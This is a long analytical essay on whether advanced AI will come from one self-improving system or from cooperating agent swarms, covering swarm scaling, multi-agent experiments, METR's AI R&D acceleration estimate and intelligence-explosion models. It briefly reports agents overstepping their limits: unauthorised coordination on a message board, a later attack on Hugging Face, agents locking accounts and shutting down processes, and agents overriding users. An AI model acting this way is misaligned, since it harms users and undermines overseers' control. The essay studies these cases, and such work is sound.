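The announcement started a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of Claude. They used both Claude and Codex heavily. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI started only after hearing about their progress and did not answer when he asked whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions.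 OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof for the full problem followed a method similar to the pair's. If their drafts did reach the model through training, some of the thinking behind the proof came from them and not from the swarm.

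The result also doesn't show how much the swarm added, because the model was new as well. OpenAI had been training it only since 28 August, describes it as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the run. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) adds that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to 10,000 and cost millions of dollars. So the model improved while the number of agents and the amount of computing grew. OpenAI did not report how one agent would have done with the same number of tokens, or how 10,000 agents would have done without sending messages.

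### What ten times as many agents are worth

*Swarm Scaling*, a short 2026 post by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how effectively agents combine their work. Clark (2026) quotes and discusses it in *Import AI 475*. Ord treats a swarm as another way to use more computing on a problem. In his example, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to do equally well. Each agent in the swarm therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked in parallel, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

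This gives a value for λ, the exponent that measures how well parallel workers add up. Four agents did as much as one agent working twice as long, so 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. More generally, Ord finds that using ten times as many agents is like giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Then 10^λ lies between 3 and 5, and λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Every further tenfold increase multiplies the gain by the same three to five:

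| Number of agents | Worth in one agent's tokens, low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 9 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 | 27 times | 125 times |
| 10,000 | 81 times | 625 times |

If Ord's rate held for the Navier–Stokes swarm, its 10,000 agents did as much as one agent would have done with 81 to 625 times the tokens each of them used. They wrote about 13 million tokens each on average, so one agent would have needed 1 to 8 billion, far fewer than the swarm's 130 billion. But at the same writing speed, that agent would have taken ten months to six years instead of 88 hours.

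These figures are only a rough guide. Four agents are far fewer than 10,000, and most of the 10,000 joined after the start. The calculation also assumes that one agent could work for years without losing track of its task. Clark thinks returns could improve as researchers learn to make agents cooperate, since agents working together have already achieved more than they could have separately.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that extra agents help with speed but do much less for intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He finds that gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. With 100 agents, the gains in experiments are already far smaller than those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion. He concedes that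 there is less experimental data than he would like and says he will revise his view as more arrives.

Naam and Ord could both be right, because λ compares many agents with one agent that has more tokens, but doesn't measure how much the extra tokens help. Suppose a single agent solves another 10% of a set of hard problems each time its tokens increase tenfold. With λ at 0.5, each tenfold increase in agents would add only 5%. Going from one agent to 10,000 would add 20% while using 10,000 times as many tokens. So λ can be fairly high even when a large increase in agents adds very little to what the swarm can solve.

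Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much this matters while the models themselves keep improving at a steady, impressive rate, a doubt that favours the single-system view.

Part of the loss comes from the structure of the work. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, where an agent can start a step only after the earlier steps it builds on are finished. The simulated tasks have about 723 steps in 17 layers, a size taken from a real search for a better way to train a language model. If every step took an hour, one agent would need about 723 hours, while a swarm of any size would need at least 17 because each layer has to wait for the one before it. Even 10,000 agents would therefore be at most about 43 times faster than one. In the simulation, steps in later layers take longer, which lowers the limit further.

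In that real search, the best recipe lay 94% of the way down the network, at the end of a long chain of earlier improvements. A large swarm can try more variations in each layer and keep the best, like the team in Miles's toy model, but it still has to go through the layers in order.

### Work that suits a group

Anthropic compared cooperating agents with agents working separately in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum, and the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also used its standard method, which runs agents in parallel without coordination.

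The Chinese article *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) summarizes the study and gives the results for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The cooperating agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using about 6.5 million. The cooperating agents therefore used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw and the separate agents 310,000, which looks like a large gain from cooperation.

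Most of this gain disappears in a fairer comparison. The swarm had chosen to search more of the code, and about half of the flaws it found were in places the separate agents had not been told to search. In the core directories that both searched, the cost per flaw was about the same. Twelve flaws appeared on both lists, which is more than half of what the separate agents found, though the summary calls the two methods highly complementary because the overlap was only 12.

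Cooperation changed how the agents worked, but it did not make them more efficient at searching the same code. Although all 45 had the same instructions, they decided for themselves where to look, built tools and began to specialise. Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to become more effective than separate searching as models improve.

Searching for flaws is unusually easy to divide among agents, because one can search a file without waiting for another to finish a different one. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its research system, where groups of agents did especially well on questions that require several independent searches at once. The company compares this to human history, in which societies gained far more from coordination than individuals gained in intelligence. That is the social claim in brief, but the evidence offered for it comes from the kind of task where a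 group has the greatest advantage.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested a wider range of work, comparing one agent with several kinds of team, all with the same tools and computing budgets. Teams did much better than the single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate questions. On a planning task in which every move affects the next, every type of team did worse, because passing partial results around used up effort that the single agent could spend on the problem. The best team design also depended on the task. A central coordinator caught many errors that independent agents let through.

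Anthropic's agents had the same difficulty when they wrote software together. The Chinese summary says that adding agents did not automatically make work on tasks that depend on one another more efficient, and that some groups avoided conflict by dividing the job so completely that their members stopped cooperating.

### Failing to share what one agent knows

A group should have an advantage when its members know different things. Psychologists test this with a *hidden profile*, a decision in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, and only one or a few members know the facts that favour the right one. For example, every member of a hiring committee may have read a candidate's excellent references, while only one knows that the candidate's licence has expired. Human groups often fail such tests because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

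Anthropic gave a test of this kind to groups of four AI agents. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four #598* that with most model families, the groups chose correctly in only 17–36% of runs, while a single agent that received all the evidence was right nearly every time. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and Azhar and Warren say they don't know why this model was an exception.

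An earlier benchmark, *HiddenBench* (2025), found much the same. Groups of agents reached the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the information, and performance got worse as the groups grew.

These experiments measure how much a group loses by failing to share information, not whether the group beats its members. Without discussion, the agents who had seen only the shared evidence would probably have chosen the wrong option and outvoted the others. A group that was right in 30% of runs may therefore have gained something from talking, but it gained much less than it could have, and giving all the documents to one agent would have been simpler and better.

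AI agents can often gather what they know in a single agent, which people can rarely do in a single mind. Hayek's case for markets rested on the difficulty of gathering scattered knowledge this way, but one agent can copy a file to another almost instantly. Groups of agents would still have an advantage if there were too much evidence for one agent to read, or if the owners of the evidence refused to share it.

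People may also want agents of their own. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this arrangement in four simulated settings where several users had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. They used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four settings, the users as a group did worse when each had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents sometimes stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests, or made unsupported claims about other people.

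Some of these failures came from poor organisation. Agents sharing a budget did better when they had a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. In the food-ordering task, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. The models did not change, so the improvement came from how the group was organised, as the social claim predicts. But these changes repaired groups that had been doing worse than a single agent.

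### Models that organise themselves

Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Science* article, argue with Manyika in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that general-purpose AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. The consultant Mark Neely explains in *Agent networks* (2026) that the three think the intelligence of such a network will lie in its rules, procedures and feedback. They also think, on his account, that good *orchestration*, the software that divides work among models and combines the results, can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter.

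Neely also quotes their remark that an agent, as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools, "appears singular, but is a multitude". By that definition, even a lone agent's success would support the social claim. Calling a chain of thought a society has the same drawback. The claim about orchestration is easier to test.

In developing Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, Moonshot trained one model as an *orchestrator* that decides how to split up a task, starts specialised agents for the parts and runs them in parallel. The agents under it did not change during this training. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports that a single agent scored 60.6 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, while the swarm scored 78.4. The swarm also finished 4.5 times faster.

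Because the workers did not change, this is close to a gain from better organisation alone. However, web research divides easily, and if the swarm used more tokens than the single agent, some of the gain came from the extra computing. The better organisation also came from improving an individual model, since training changed the orchestrator's weights.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, expects models to take over more of this work. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong to think that people would have to design groups of agents as carefully as they design companies. He describes OpenAI's coordination of the Navier–Stokes swarm as remarkably thin. The company sorted the agents into groups, redirected them once and used Codex to spread good ideas, and the agents organized the rest themselves. Mollick sees this as an example of the "bitter lesson", the repeated discovery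 in AI that general methods with more computing power beat rules that people carefully worked out.

People did little of the work, but their part may have been important. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, moved the agents to it, and arranged for the groups to share ideas. Nobody knows whether the agents would have made those choices themselves. In Mollick's own smaller trial, a little guidance made a big difference to how Codex organized its agents. It started three when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for an article, and thirteen when he described three teams in a few sentences. He doesn't say whether thirteen agents had better ideas than three.

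Agents have also organised themselves for purposes nobody intended. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) cites an estimate by the research groups METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in a later attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without a human plan.

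If organising is a skill that models learn, the two views are harder to separate. Groups of Mythos 5 did far better on the hidden-profile test than groups of most other models, even though the groups were the same size and faced the same kind of decision. A better individual model can apparently make a much better group, just as children's ability to learn from others let them use a culture that apes raised in human homes could not.

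### One mind run many times?

The agents in the Navier–Stokes swarm ran on the same model, so they began with the same knowledge and weaknesses. They diverged only through what they read and wrote during the run. Whether such a group is a society depends largely on how different its members become.

Agents may hardly differ on small choices. Azhar and Warren report that when 30 agents received the same coding task, 18 of them gave their branch, a working copy of the code, the same name. The name doesn't matter, but similar agreement about which idea to try first would waste most of a swarm's effort. Azhar and Warren think agents lack both diversity and the institutions, such as reputation and protection for a lone dissenter, that help human groups make use of disagreement.

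The cost of similarity is easy to calculate for a group that averages its members' forecasts. Suppose all N forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

forecasters whose errors are independent. If ρ is 0.3, ten copies are worth 2.7 independent forecasters, and 10,000 copies are worth 3.3. Adding copies can never raise the figure above 1/ρ.

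In a mathematical search, unlike a forecast, one agent's success is enough even if all the others are wrong. Copies are useful as long as they try different things, and OpenAI gave its groups different versions of the problem and encouraged different approaches. But running more copies won't help much if the model is unlikely ever to think of the necessary idea. Many copies of the Go program KataGo, for example, would have missed the same attack.

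Giving copies different roles might make them differ more. In *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, Pawel Jozefiak (2026) compared five agents that had different roles and information with five clones, but the trial can't show whether variety helped. The varied team had a lower average squared error over 4,130 forecasts (0.0225 against the clones' 0.0275). However, Jozefiak reports that he had supplied a base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15, and a fixed forecast that ignored all the evidence did as well as either team. His reason for running the trial is still sound, because a second copy that reads the same material adds computing but no new information.

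A swarm of AI agents is more like the cells of one body than like a human society. The cells carry the same genes but become nerve, muscle and liver by responding to different surroundings, and together they can do things that a pile of identical cells could not. Biologists call the joining of like units into a new individual a fraternal transition. Anthropic's 45 agents specialized in this way to a small extent when they divided up the search for security flaws. They also met one of the conditions that West and colleagues set for a new individual, since they had a common goal and little reason for conflict.

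That harmony came more from the shared goal than from the shared weights. In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals. According to the Chinese summary, more capable agents sometimes locked accounts or shut down processes before working out the cause of the conflict. To avoid the quarrels of human organisations, Bostrom's copy clan would need a common purpose as well as a common origin. The Navier–Stokes swarm had both, which makes it closer to one mind run thousands of times than to a society. A team such as Buckmaster and Alpöge's is more like a society, because its two people and several different models brought different knowledge to the same problem.

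## AI laboratories that automate their own research

When agents do research on AI itself, their results go into the next model, and copies of that model help to build the one after it. The Navier–Stokes swarm, by contrast, solved a problem in mathematics, and its proof did not improve the model that found it. Good described this loop of self-improvement in 1965, and companies now run it. It is the present form of the single-system view, although the "single" system includes a staff of researchers, many copies of the model and buildings full of chips.

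### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about where an intelligence explosion would happen. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden take-off.

Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to start improving itself, become vastly superhuman within weeks or even hours, and leave the rest of the world behind. He drew on the step from apes to humans, and he compared this self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each splitting atom sets off more than one other on average and dies out if it sets off fewer.

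Hanson also thought that AI could make growth much faster, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, as it had after farming and industry spread. In his view, an intelligent system consists mostly of a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge. No project can produce more than a small share of them, so a project that trades improvements with others will beat one that keeps everything to itself.

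Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about a real example, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools. Hanson pointed out that the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that its process of improvement wasn't recursive enough, because the new tools didn't change the team's brains. An AI laboratory doesn't have that limitation, since the model it improves also does some of the thinking.

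The laboratories of 2026 don't fit either forecast neatly. Several are automating their research at the same time, and people carry knowledge between them. In August, Axios reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. Google is supplying computing power. But the laboratories don't trade knowledge freely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed outside evaluators a lot of internal data and then removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers". The removal supports both Hanson's belief that one laboratory's discoveries are useful to others and Yudkowsky's belief that a leader may be able to keep its discoveries to itself.

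### When the loop speeds up

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, turned the chain-reaction question into a model that others now use. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains the model's central condition in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Doubling research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips unchanged, must at least double the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many digital researchers, who can produce the next doubling sooner.

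In the model, A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a laboratory gets from a fixed stock of chips, and E is all the effective research effort so far. They are related by

A = Eʳ

The *return on research*, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles once. For A to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

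2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes a little over four and the third about three, and the total never exceeds about 20 months, however many doublings there are. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. If the first again takes six months, the second takes eight months, the third takes eleven, and the tenth takes more than seven years.

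This calculation assumes that a doubled workforce does twice as much useful research. If the laboratory spends its gains on more agents working in parallel, a doubled workforce does only 2^λ times as much, and the factor becomes

2^(1/r − λ)

The table shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before it.

| Return on research, r | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
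| 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The loop speeds up only if λ × r is greater than 1. At r = 1.5, an ordinary value, λ has to be above 0.67, which falls within Ord's estimated range for swarms of about 0.5 to 0.7. Whether self-improvement speeds up then depends on how well agents work together. According to Clark, Ord had hoped to find a lower λ because it would have made an explosion less likely.

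Writers use r in different ways, and the difference can reverse a forecast. In the formula above, r leaves out crowding among researchers, which λ covers. The question from 80,000 Hours is about raw research effort, so the answer already includes crowding, and a result above one means that the loop speeds up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the exponent in a growth equation:

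dA/dt = k Aʳ, where r = 1 + λ − β

Here k is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. β equals 1 divided by the r of the earlier formula. Ord's r also includes λ, and the loop speeds up if Ord's r is above 1. An r of 1.5 in the earlier formula becomes 1.33 in Ord's if λ is 1, and 0.83 if λ is 0.5.

Suppose past research shows that efficiency doubled 1.5 times each time the number of human researchers doubled. That figure already reflects how much people get in one another's way. If agents do so equally, the figure stays at 1.5, and the loop speeds up because the figure is above one. A forecaster who mistakes it for the crowding-free r and multiplies it by a λ of 0.5 gets 0.75 and predicts that the loop will fizzle out. 80,000 Hours reports that estimates from past algorithmic research leave a good chance that the figure is above one, though it could be below.

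### More workers, not cleverer ones

Ord points out that A measures efficiency in these models, so the agents become cheaper to run and more numerous but never more intelligent. He calls the result "a labour explosion" and says that nobody using this approach has really modelled an intelligence explosion. This point matters a good deal to the dispute with Evans and colleagues.

The standard mathematics of recursive self-improvement describes a growing society of equally able workers, which is closer to the social claim than to Good's argument. Ord sees it as a rough lower bound, because a laboratory could also use its researchers to make smarter ones. The model can't be used to estimate how much that would add, and it doesn't address Bostrom's indivisible problems, which no number of ordinary workers can solve.

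A laboratory could also use its gains to make its agents faster. Doubling an agent's speed doesn't increase crowding, so the λ = 1 column applies as long as experiments keep up with the agents. This isn't always possible, because software that halves the cost of running a model doesn't necessarily make the model write faster.

Ord's own doubts concern the most extreme forecasts, in which progress becomes infinitely fast by some finite date. Such forecasts require the *generation time*, the time one round of the loop takes, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose each model is ten times as capable as the last, but people or agents need a month to train and test it. After a year the models would be a trillion times as capable, but progress would never become infinitely fast. If the generation time instead halves with every round, even small, equal improvements add up without limit before a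 fixed date.

He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. This happens if dA/dt is proportional to A log A, which could describe a population of researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows. Training runs and tests take time, so accelerating progress would probably end once nobody could shorten the cycle further, but a great deal could change before then.

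### METR's measurement

The best evidence on how fast the self-improvement loop now runs comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free tokens.

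METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

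When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR says it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

AI research by AI is not the only possible cause of faster improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures of ability and linked it to reasoning models, a new technique rather than automated research. But METR's baseline period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't fully explain a later change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The researchers guessed that AI assistance accounted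 for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

The reasons for the 80% are mostly secret. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check the benchmark trend far better than its cause.

### A tenfold speed-up of researchers

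Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers.

Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast, after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

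Next, researchers need chips to test their ideas. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute fixed, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. The range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI must be larger after several months of fast progress than at the start just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the required boost is a factor of about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

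The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, and said its own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Cotra's figure also depends on the square root. If experiments matter less than she assumes, a smaller boost to researchers would explain the same progress.

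She compares each researcher to someone in a "time warp bubble" who lives through ten days for every day outside, and warns against picturing them as a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much without the speedup, no matter how many people it hired. At Ord's values of λ, it would take 27 to 100 times as many workers to match a tenfold increase in everyone's speed.

METR's public findings don't show how much of the boost came from better models and how much from running more copies of them. The boost may seem to support the single-system view, since speed is a property of each member rather than of how they work together, but each of Anthropic's researchers may be directing many agents at once. One way to separate the two effects would be to test last year's model with this year's number of agents, and this year's model with last year's number.

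### Doubling the pace without running away

A loop can speed research up a great deal and still fall short of an explosion. Suppose people make an improvement of 10%, which helps AI to contribute another 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The total is 20%, so the loop has doubled progress and then run out. In general, if each unit of improvement leads to a further s units, the total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

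for any s below 1. Only when s reaches 1 can the loop sustain itself without help from more chips or more people.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. On the simplest reading, that puts s between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop adds 11 to 25% to the progress people would make without it. Naam argues that keeping up the pace already takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He also interprets OpenAI's data as evidence of a weak loop. He says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

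His essay appeared in late September, nearly six weeks before METR's assessment. METR's results considerably weaken his argument that there were no signs of acceleration. His argument about rising costs still stands, and Cotra's third step relies on the same effect. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from November, converts METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). If that speed-up lasts, s is about 0.4, at least twice Naam's value. If it is partly a one-off gain from handing over tasks that AI could suddenly do, s could be lower, and a single year of data isn't enough to tell which is the case.

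METR's result surprised Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their forecasts had barely changed. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They reached the date in several ways:

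| What they extended into the future | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of improvement in research taste (judgement about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Software research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

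The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, because most rely on data from one company over about a year. The full model's date also moves later when the forecasters require its runs to match a smaller speed-up in May. They published quickly, warn of possible errors, and say they couldn't firmly conclude why their earlier model had failed. Their forecast is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it depends heavily on METR's estimate, and some of the methods assume that the recent trend will continue.

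In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

### Chips as a limit

The most likely bottleneck is computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a deep split among experts over whether software progress can drive further software progress on its own or depends on chips, whose supply can't grow as quickly. It calls for experiments to settle the question.

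If a project needs six weeks of thinking and coding and four weeks of waiting for test runs, agents that work ten times as fast finish it in 4.6 weeks instead of ten, a speed-up of about 2.2. Infinitely fast agents would still need four weeks, so the speed-up could never pass 2.5. Cotra's formula has no such ceiling. Ten times the labour always gives 3.2 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the progress. Both versions are consistent with METR's doubling, but they lead to very different predictions about what happens next.

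Better software eases the shortage of computing power, because more efficient training methods let the same chips run more experiments of a given size. It helps less if ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, since researchers then have to test them at full scale.

When chips are scarce, better researchers are more useful than additional ones. Ten thousand extra agents would have to share the same machines to test their ideas. A researcher with better judgement skips experiments that would have failed and learns more from the rest, which may be why Lifland and colleagues give research taste a prominent place in their forecasts. In this respect, compute limits favour the single-system view, even though they make an intelligence explosion less likely.

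Organisation matters too, because someone has to decide who uses the chips. According to a DeepMind paper that Clark describes, AI scientists in general will run short of physical resources and ways of testing ideas well before they run short of plausible ideas. The paper proposes a market in which they would bid for experiments, which would apply Hayek's price system to agents that compete for equipment.

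### What is improving itself?

People often mean different things by recursive self-improvement, and two economists at METR (2026) complained in July that this had caused a lot of confusion. Ord uses the term even where humans do almost all the work, and by that definition the process has been under way for years. Axios reserves the full version for AI that repeatedly helps to build better successors with minimal human guidance. That had not yet happened in August, when humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

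The laboratory is therefore the unit of cognition. It can do what no member can do alone, since a model can't train its successor without chips and a human researcher can't write code as fast as a hundred agents. It is harder to say whether the laboratory outperforms the same people and agents working separately, because much of what it adds is money, machines and a shared record of earlier experiments, which would also help a single agent.

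The answer to the third question, whether the members also improved, is an unusually clear yes. METR's main measure tracks the scores of individual models, so the speedup it shows is in how fast individual models improve. Umma's accounting office did not make its scribes cleverer, and primate brains took millions of years to grow. At Anthropic, the group's main product is a better model, which then joins the group. A finished model keeps its abilities if it leaves the laboratory, but it needs the laboratory to keep improving.

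Bratton and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to be social, like the major transitions in the history of life. The laboratory's research process supports their view, but its product contradicts it. Whether the laboratory remains a society depends partly on whether humans keep choosing the goals and checking the results. If agents took over both tasks, and all of them were copies of one model, the laboratory would be much closer to Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine.

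In *What comes after AGI?*, Tim Genewein (2026), a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists four pathways from AGI, or roughly human-level AI, to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. He treats them as routes that can compound one another rather than alternatives.

In the model of the loop, more computing power raises the number of agents a laboratory can run at any level of efficiency. A new paradigm could make ideas easier to find again, which raises r. Better coordination raises λ. Self-improvement is the feedback that turns each gain in efficiency into more research. At r = 1.5, a laboratory whose agents coordinate at λ = 0.6 would see each doubling of efficiency take about 5% longer than the last. If the agents found a better way to share results and λ rose to 0.75, each doubling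 would take about 6% less time than the last, even though no individual agent had become better at research.

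## What each view implies for forecasting and safety

Forecasters who expect a single system to improve itself past human level should watch the best model's test scores and the speed of AI research, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic. If they instead expect the next gain to come from interaction among agents, they should watch what groups of agents achieve when the underlying model stays the same. Few benchmarks track this, so a forecaster who relied on published scores could miss such a gain.

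### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate the two kinds of progress in an economic model of firms. *Competence* is how good the workers, human or AI, are at tasks such as coding and writing. *Coordination* is how well they work together. In the simplest version, a firm of m workers produces, per worker,

L · e^(φm / (1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(c − 1)

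L is competence, c is coordination, and φ sets how much the firm gains from dividing up the work. Those gains level off as the firm grows. If c is below 1, the last term meanwhile shrinks, because each worker has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker therefore peaks at a certain size:

best m = φ / (1 − c) − 1

In the paper's example φ is 1.75, and workers with a coordination of 0.75 do best in firms of six. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best size, so more competent workers produce more at every size, but the best size stays the same.

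Imas and colleagues call AI *supercooperative* if its coordination is above 1, in which case one giant firm of AI agents would take over production in a large enough market. They put today's agents at 0.48 to 0.68, based on Ord's work on swarms. On his measure, a value above 1 would mean that ten agents achieve more than one agent with ten times as many tokens, which would be very strong evidence for the social claim. Imas and colleagues also cite an interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown credits coordination among agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. For now, the best model's scores look like the more useful indicator.

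The sharp threshold comes from the formula, and real swarms may not have one. Adding agents might help up to a hundred and hurt after that. Imas and colleagues describe supercooperation as a stylised property and expect regulation, competition and limited capacity to stop one firm from absorbing everything. Still, in their model, a rise in coordination from 0.99 to 1.01 reorganises the economy, and it might not show up on any test of individual AI models. They propose benchmarks that run growing numbers of identical copies with fixed computing power per copy.

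Firm size may indirectly indicate whether competence or coordination is improving. In the model, better competence alone can make firms smaller. This fits a finding, cited in the paper, that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. A shift towards much larger firms made up mostly of agents would suggest that coordination had improved. Imas expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

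The model also shows how a group can beat a better individual. Suppose a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Because the formula for competence penalises a weak skill, each has a competence of only 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI model that scores 4 on both skills beats either specialist but loses to the team unless it coordinates better. Ten copies of it still score 4 on both because copies add no variety. This lack of variety is a problem for safety as well as for output.

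### Roles, courts and auditors

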